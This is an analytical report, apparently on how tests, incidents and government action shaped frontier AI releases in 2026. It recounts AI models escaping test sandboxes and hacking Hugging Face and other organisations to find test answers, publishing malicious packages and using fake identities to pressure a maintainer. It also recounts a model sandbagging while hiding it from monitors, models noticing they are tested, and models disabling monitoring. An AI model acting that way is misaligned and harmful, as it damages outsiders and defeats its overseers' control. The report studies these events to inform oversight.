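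Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor, and nobody has published the Amazon report. But Anthropic was right to compare the results with weaker models, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it only gets a strong model to do what freely available models already do. Still, officials could reasonably have worried that there were other ways around the filter, and that the next person to find one would get more out of the model.

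Capability results probably influenced the order indirectly. The bypass of Fable 5's filters was alarming only because of the hacking ability they were meant to block, which Anthropic had publicised in April. Concern about the underlying model, or about foreign access to it, explains better than the bypass why the order also covered Mythos 5.

However, a high score on a hacking test did not by itself lead to a government order. UK AISI had already found that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, but OpenAI was still selling it. Fable 5 also cannot have failed the executive order's own benchmarks, because the government did not finalise its framework until August.

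According to Anthropic, the US government and UK AISI both tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch by attacking its filters. Those tests did not lead to an order either.

Political hostility is the main rival explanation. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to control other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. Hostility could explain why officials responded so severely to a modest finding. But if the main aim was to punish Anthropic, it is harder to explain why the government lifted the controls after 18 days and asked OpenAI to restrict a model in the meantime. The jailbreak report probably prompted the order, and the bad relationship may have made it harsher.

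### How the models returned

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald reported that CAISI approved the new safeguards and quoted Lutnick as saying his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

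CAISI tested the safeguards while the model was unavailable, and officials then decided when customers could use it again. CAISI did not have this role in 2024, but no published evidence shows that its results determined the date. If CAISI also considered the old safeguards very strong, its tests do not explain why the government needed to remove the model.

The new filter interrupted more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic thought the Amazon technique had bypassed the filters only for requests that were probably harmless and were blocked as a safety margin. Without the order, the company might well have kept the old filter to avoid annoying more programmers. Together, the bypass report and the order changed both access and safeguards, though the change in access lasted less than three weeks.

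Anthropic objected that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It did support giving the government power to block unsafe launches, under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
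- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort is needed to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the last, because asking a model to fix faulty code requires little ingenuity. The proposed scale does not establish how severe a technique must be to justify withdrawing a model, which was the point in dispute.

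### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans for the model and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and gave officials their names. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited release bad news and said it came "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes both the announcement and Altman's post.

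This case shows more clearly than most what would have happened without the government's request, because Altman stated the original plan, the change and that the government had asked for it. A company has little reason to invent a government request that makes its product less available. At least 12 days passed before the government cleared the broad launch.

It is much less clear that a test result caused the request. *Fables*, a newsletter article, quotes an Axios report that Lutnick wanted "all relevant parts of the government" to have tested and approved the model. *Fables* guesses that these included the National Security Agency and CAISI. If the report is right, officials restricted GPT-5.6 because testing was unfinished, much as Google held back Deep Think in 2025. Officials may also have seen something worrying in the preview, but no such finding is public.

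OpenAI complied without a published legal order. The government had just forced a competitor's model off the market, so the request would have been hard to refuse. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the restriction as the best route to wider access but did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

### A licensing system in practice

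Some observers concluded that frontier developers now needed permission to launch. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary programme as an involuntary approval system. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress made the argument most fully, writing that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

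Conner accepted that another administration might have taken similar action over Anthropic's models, but was more worried about abuse. With no public rules, officials could approve a favoured company's model and hold back its competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for UK AISI because it depends on American companies for access to most of the leading models.

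The government says the system is voluntary. The executive order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the launch of an industry accord in September. A separate article in Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created a compulsory system anyway, because it cited no law that would allow one.

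The legal point is sound, but it doesn't determine what happens in practice. Commerce already had the power to control exports, and it had used it to take a model away from American as well as foreign customers. Lutnick also spoke of approving Fable 5, though a voluntary process would not require approval. In June and July 2026, two leading developers could not offer a new model widely until officials agreed. This worked like a licence requirement, but two cases in one summer do not establish that every frontier model needs a licence. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

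Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether tests influence releases. The White House finalised its framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the government delayed a model's release because the model did badly on a classified benchmark, the public could not distinguish that from a delay for political reasons.

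### UK results published after release

UK AISI published two important results on OpenAI's Astra models after OpenAI had made them available to customers. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after the general release of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI reported that the model carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without permission and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other programs rely on. This was an alignment finding. The institute had also encountered the problem itself in an incident during one of its cyber tests.

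The second result, on hacking ability, appeared on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The designers had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in.

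Models had progressed quickly since April, when Mythos Preview became the first to complete the institute's smaller, weakly defended network. The December test was still easier than a real attack would have been, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended.

When the results were published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale too. OpenAI may have seen the results sooner, and the GPT-6 Astra system card had included earlier findings from the institute. The results supported the Critical rating that OpenAI had already given both models. If they had contradicted a lower rating, they would have been published too late to affect either launch, but OpenAI could still have tightened the safeguards or restricted access.

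## Incidents compared with tests as causes of change

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real companies and people while testers were measuring their hacking ability. Both developers then paused some of their training. Dangerous capability evaluations are supposed to prompt changes before anything goes wrong, so this section compares what these incidents changed with what test results had changed.

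### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, with their usual protections against hacking reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They obtained limited private data and a range of internal credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, took part, but a research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage.

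The models first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the break-in.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw a model reach the internet without permission. In early July, the models' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team closed some of the gaps. But the people leading that response did not realise what the models had been doing, and the hacking tests resumed.

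The table lists what OpenAI did after the break-in.

| What changed | Extent | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Paused at once, then reviewed one by one | The incident |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Paused for two weeks | The incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| Test and training environments | Stronger isolation from the internet and from each other | The incident, with the strictest rules for Astra and other hacking work |
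| Monitoring | Extended to all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The incident |
| Monitoring of Astra | Extended to every use of the model with tools | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| The research model | Deactivated and encrypted | The incident |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released some weeks late | The pause, then extra safety work |

OpenAI had two reasons for slowing down, the incident and Astra's results, but the results cannot have caused the first halt. OpenAI stopped the riskiest research runs immediately after the incident, more than two weeks before it concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical.

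OpenAI announced the two-week training pause without giving its dates. But a spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company had then taken extra time to make the launch safe (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). The incident probably started the delay, and the test results may have lengthened it.

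Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. The security work lasted well beyond it. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments that the company had attacked using its strongest models.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection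 open.

In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

On 28 July, UK AISI discovered similar behaviour in one of its own tests. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and it ended every run within an hour of the alert.

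Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains, for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described this more broadly as a pause in training unreleased models. Most of the training and the outside tests had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen.

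Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work was part of an effort that began in early April, more than three months before the company knew of any incident, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers also moved to security work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* mixed this effort with the later changes by presenting the transfer as current.

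Anthropic gave three reasons for the April effort: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a much larger scale, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly. The first reason is a judgement about capability, made around the time Anthropic's tests showed how good Mythos Preview was at hacking. The company cites no particular score, so the tests were at most one cause among several. But the incidents cannot have prompted the transfer, because Anthropic did not discover any of them until July.

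Nolan reports that some people in the industry thought an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had led directly to the summer pauses. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter, asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. It appeared on 28 July, after OpenAI had tightened its research controls and Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests. The incidents had prompted the letter, so any influence it had on the later training pauses was an indirect effect of the incidents.

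Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* argued that the hacks were good publicity because they demonstrated the models' power. A desire for publicity might help explain why the companies described the incidents in such detail, but it is a poor explanation for weeks of lost training.

### Incidents that happened during tests

These events are hard to classify. They happened during dangerous capability evaluations and led to large changes, so they could count as evidence that such evaluations influence developers. But evaluation scores did not cause the changes. According to OpenAI, the break-in at Hugging Face did not even raise the models' scores on ExploitGym.

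The incident, rather than the test during which it happened, appears to have caused OpenAI's first halt. If the models had got the same scores without leaving the test environment, OpenAI would have had much less reason to stop its research runs, since it had already released GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards against hacking. It would probably have reacted much as it did if the models had broken into Hugging Face during ordinary programming work, with nobody measuring their hacking ability.

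Real harm was the obvious reason for OpenAI to act. UK AISI found no resulting harm in its own case but still decided to tighten internet access and introduce live monitoring, and Anthropic stopped its tests before it had confirmed that Claude had broken into anything. In all three cases, a model had at least reached real systems when the testers expected it to stay within an exercise, and that seems to have been alarming enough to prompt a response.

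The incidents were also evidence about capability and alignment. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in implied that hacking abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings", which scores from undefended practice networks had left uncertain. On alignment, three outside investigators, including one from the safety research group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Nolan, Redwood described the behaviour as misaligned pursuit of a score, with no longer-term scheme behind it.

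The tests contributed to the danger. Testers reduce safeguards on purpose, and they set very hard tasks that reward persistence. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. Better containment can reduce this risk. Another tester, METR (2026), said an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking third parties.

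### Changes after public use

Developers have also changed products after ordinary users ran into problems. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. In response, OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and that it had launched the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had no pre-launch test for excessive agreement, but promised to add one and to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

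xAI reacted about as quickly in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The company deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok's text replies there, and later removed the instructions it blamed. But it launched Grok 4 the day after the posts drew wide attention, so the scandal did not delay its new flagship.

Protections for minors came more slowly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company introduced parental controls at the end of September. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, was sued in October 2024 over the death of a 14-year-old boy that February. A year after the lawsuit, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. The companies may not have known about the deaths at first, but the timing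 suggests the lawsuits and the attention they attracted were an important part of the pressure to act.

A company can also stop a product before launch because it expects harm, without a test result or an incident involving that product. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved a sexual "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) reports objections from employees, advisers and investors, including an adviser's warning that the company could create a "sexy suicide coach". The earlier deaths may have made that warning more persuasive, though OpenAI was also focusing on its core products.

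The problem in these cases was how the models treated ordinary users. None of the cases depended on a dangerous capability threshold, and a test of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking would not have revealed the problem.

### Speed, size and cost

The table compares the main incidents with two cases in which test results or thresholds changed a release.

| Cause | Time before the company responded | Main effect |
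|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Nine days to discover, then an immediate halt | Training paused for two weeks; Astra some weeks late |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Months to discover in some cases; tests stopped on the first day of the review | Some training environments paused for several weeks |
| Over-agreeable GPT-4o | Three days | Update withdrawn |
| Grok's abusive posts | About a day | Text replies briefly stopped |
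| Death of Adam Raine | Five months, or about one month after the lawsuit | Parental controls |
| Biology thresholds and tests, 2025 | Work began before launch | Lasting safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent |
| Hacking tests of Mythos Preview | Acted before any general release | Model kept from the public |

Companies often responded to incidents within hours or days of learning about them, but discovering them could take much longer. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in. A capability test can reveal a danger before a model's public release, which gives the company time to build a safeguard. But a test result can also be easier to dispute than an incident, because a score may be inconclusive, whereas OpenAI could not reasonably deny that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

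The summer's incidents had large effects inside the companies but smaller effects on the products they were already offering. On 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol was still OpenAI's leading released model, and Anthropic's partners still had access to Mythos 5. OpenAI had never intended to release the model it deactivated. The hacking tests of Mythos Preview affected access more, since they contributed to Anthropic's decision to keep its strongest model from the public.

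The developers had a reason to treat released models differently, because testers had reduced protections that remained in place for customers. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the company's three main incidents. Both findings come from the developers, but they help explain why neither company withdrew a model from sale.

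The two kinds of response may have similar running costs. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Anthropic's prototype biology filters had added a similar proportion to the cost of running a model. The two estimates cover different activities, and the filters Anthropic eventually launched were probably cheaper, but both estimates are substantial. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules, but gave no amount.

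Much of the harm from an incident falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials. Safeguards added because of test results can also burden outsiders. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

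Incidents also create political pressure, which confidential test scores cannot do. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to have the technical ability to throttle their systems. This pressure gives companies a reason to respond visibly but does not ensure they respond consistently. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

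### Incidents that tests may have prevented

Counting visible responses undervalues tests, because a successful test may prevent the incident that would have proved its value. If a biology evaluation leads a company to add a filter, and the filter stops someone from making a weapon, the public may see no incident and know only that the filter annoys some biologists.

The absence of disasters is weak evidence that the tests are working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 95% with the filter and 90% without it. After ten such years, an observer who initially thought it equally likely that the filter worked this well or did nothing would be only about 51% confident that it worked, even if it had in fact halved the risk.

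Experiments can provide better evidence. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less, as did the same model before this training. The company therefore suspects that its checks on training environments prevented more serious incidents.

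This is a plausible case of unseen prevention, though Anthropic was evaluating its own work and the attacks were simulated. It is also stronger evidence for checks on training than for dangerous capability evaluations, because Anthropic was looking for tasks that taught models to cheat.

OpenAI found in its review that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore have prevented the breach, but it did not apply such monitoring to these tests until the incident gave it a reason to. It had concentrated on internal use of its models and on training, which it considered riskier.

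Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company's pre-release alignment auditing also "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs about whether it was real. It added one after the incidents.

In this new test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the lower figure is, partly because its models might behave differently outside a simulation. But testers can now look for this behaviour before a launch, which they could not do when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

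## GPT-6 Astra and the first Critical rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later. The company had already slowed its work after the Hugging Face incident, so the test results were not its only reason for caution.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI based the rating mainly on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

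In ExploitBench, one of the automated tests, a model is given the details of a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and must build a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on the 41 flaws in the test, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The company suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it recalled.

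OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. During this test, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. These discoveries are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised unpublished flaws.

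The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The last two tests come from Irregular, the outside testing company that also built the tests involved in Anthropic's incidents.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
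| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's own containment tools | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long simulated attacks solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack widely used, well-protected software. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate exercise, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

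The evidence for a Critical rating was strong but not overwhelming. The threshold refers to many hardened systems, but OpenAI describes successful attacks on only one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to justify a High rating, but it chose the more restrictive one. The UK AI Security Institute's December results later supported that choice.

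Readers could judge the Critical rating more easily if OpenAI had said in advance what would justify it. For each biology test, the system card gives the scores that would suggest a model had reached the High and Critical thresholds. Astra exceeded three of the four scores for High and none of the four for Critical, so OpenAI rated it High in biology. The card gives no such scores for the hacking tests, so readers cannot tell how much worse Astra would have had to do on them to remain High.

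### What the frameworks required at Critical

To release Astra under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards brought the model down two levels, from Critical to Medium. Under the 2025 revision, it had to show only that the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

| Framework | Rule | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Release only at Medium or below after safeguards | Released it without publishing a grade after safeguards |
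| 2023 | Develop further only at High or below after safeguards | Continued development under stricter controls |
| 2025 | Halt development until the company has specified safeguards and security for Critical | Paused work that did not meet new security rules and let some other work continue |
| 2025 | Keep risk sufficiently low during development | Encrypted the weights, isolated test environments and monitored all use with tools |
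| 2025 | Keep risk sufficiently low at release | Released it after the leadership judged the safeguards sufficient |

OpenAI's statements about Astra's rating rely on its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version appears to have been in force at the launch, because OpenAI still described revising the framework as future work on 18 August, and the system card's definition of Critical matches the 2025 text. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

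Whether OpenAI obeyed the rule to halt development is debatable. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. When OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical, on 7 August 2026, it paused internal work on the model only where that work did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, it was still putting those requirements in place. Some training and testing met them, but a significant number of other jobs remained paused.

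Read strictly, the framework required OpenAI to stop all development of a possibly Critical model until the new standard was complete. Read more loosely, it required a halt only once OpenAI had confirmed the rating, and by then OpenAI had a standard. The wording allows the looser reading, partly because OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 revision, mentions only safeguards during development, not a halt. But OpenAI has not published a full Critical standard, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the standard was.

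### The added protections and their costs

OpenAI released Astra in stages. On 3 September, it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave the most advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through an access level called Daybreak Blue.

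OpenAI also trained Astra to better resist jailbreaks. On a set of hacking requests designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the filters applied to customers. OpenAI could switch accounts that seemed risky to a stricter setting, in which the model refused most requests with both defensive and offensive uses. Four private testing organisations looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them.

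The main addition was a system that monitors Astra for actions against its user's wishes. It checks the model's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task if it detects a serious problem. OpenAI applied it to all external use of Astra with tools. But the system runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step, so it may intervene only after some harm has occurred. It also cannot automatically pause certain API requests that carry no record of earlier steps.

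OpenAI said this monitoring had a "significant compute cost" but gave no figure for customers' use. It also warned that the checks could slow, pause or stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review a paused task and resume it, but through the API the task stops.

Defenders without special access lost the most. Security staff often write a small exploit to prove a flaw is real before fixing it, and some organisations pay people to attack their systems. The table shows the share of such tasks that each model completed.

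| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | Astra, standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove a flaw is real | 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 92% |
| Authorised practice attacks | 8% | 7.4% | 66% | 76.9% |

With standard access, Astra blocked nearly all of this work, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, blocked almost as much. The division between ordinary users and vetted defenders therefore existed before the Critical rating, which made the restrictions slightly tighter. Those restrictions also withhold more capability from ordinary users than before, because Astra is better at hacking than Sol.

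### Findings that pointed the other way

The new monitoring relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI found had become a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Astra wrote less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and left out incriminating information more often. It was also better at controlling its reasoning, following testers' instructions about form or content in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the figures were 93% and 48%.

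This would matter most if Astra tried to hide something. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal that they were doing so. A monitor reading only the models' reasoning caught Sol almost every time but caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the affected questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect such behaviour reliably. Future capability ratings could therefore be too low if a model secretly underperformed. Astra's own Critical rating is less vulnerable to this problem because a model cannot fake a working exploit.

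Other results were reassuring. In one set of tests, monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all of its attempts at sabotage, although OpenAI's working system did not always treat these attempts as urgent. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise complex reasoning as ordinary text. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade detection, so they measure what it can do more than what it tends to do.

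The UK AI Security Institute ran alignment tests to see how Astra tends to behave. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%, Astra took harmful actions outside the exercise, such as trying to get malicious code into a public software project. Some runs included fake identities. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra took harmful actions outside the exercise in only 2 of 500 runs.

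OpenAI had run a similar test with a much better result. It placed tempting but forbidden targets near some of the hardest hacking tasks and removed the models' usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's test involved only two planted services, while the institute simulated the wider internet, so Astra may have learned to be cautious in one kind of situation but not in another. It may also have realised that the institute's internet was fake, since it often raised that possibility in its reasoning. The institute did not know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

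Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra. It found much less falsification than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but at the highest reasoning setting about half of Astra's samples contained a mention that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence of its alignment. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its own tests did not prove Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

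### OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient after the Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on them. Only a summary of the report is public, because the full version contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI also argued that defenders need strong models to fix flaws before attackers find them, which would justify access for defenders but not necessarily for everyone else.

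OpenAI's answer to the weaker monitoring was that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. An automated judge found serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI said this result and its other alignment tests made it "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

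The comparison is relevant because customers already had GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra can do more damage when it misbehaves, so halving the rate may not halve the harm. Even a low rate can produce many cases, and a million customer tasks would produce about 630 serious flags if they were like those of OpenAI's staff. The comparison is also less convincing if Astra is better than Sol at hiding misbehaviour, since the judge relied on the model's written reasoning.

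OpenAI said it would not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that models were aligned. It did not say what the limit was, though a stated limit would have given outsiders something to check at the next launch.

### Whether Critical still stops a launch

*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented the launch as OpenAI warning about the model and releasing it anyway. Considerable evidence supports that reading. The company gave Astra its highest danger rating and was rolling it out to paying customers within days. It announced the rating and its confidence in the safeguards in the same statement, so it never publicly acknowledged having a Critical model that it considered unsafe to release. OpenAI also wrote the standard, judged whether it had met it, and kept most of the evidence private.

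OpenAI also had strong reasons to launch. Axios reports that Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips. Each week of delay also left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 alone in the market. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, called the model a clear competitor to Fable 5 and noted that the two were priced the same.

The other reading is that the rating changed what OpenAI launched and who could use it. The best evidence comes from comparing Astra with GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September. OpenAI rated both High for cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. Only Astra, which it had rated Critical, got stronger safeguards, though all three models came out in the same month and had similar training data.

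The capability finding is the most likely reason that OpenAI added the new customer monitoring to Astra but not to GPT-5.6 Sol or Sol's successor. If the Hugging Face incident had been the only reason, OpenAI would have had at least as much reason to add it to Sol, which took part in the break-in, and to Sol's successor. Cost could also explain the difference, because expensive monitoring is harder to justify on a cheap model. The incident did contribute to the new monitoring, which OpenAI based on an internal system that came out of it.

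The delay is weaker evidence, because the incident started it. OpenAI disclosed its concern on 7 August, 27 days before the launch and before its safeguards were ready. That disclosure is evidence against the suspicion that the company acknowledges danger only once it can say it is under control. OpenAI probably spent some of the 27 days on protections that a model rated High would not have needed, but it has not said how many days.

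A Critical rating no longer means that OpenAI will withhold a model, but it did lead to tighter conditions on Astra's release. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to withhold Astra if it judged the safeguards inadequate, but the Astra case cannot show whether OpenAI would have done so. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it attributed that decision to alignment results, so the cancellation does not answer that question either.

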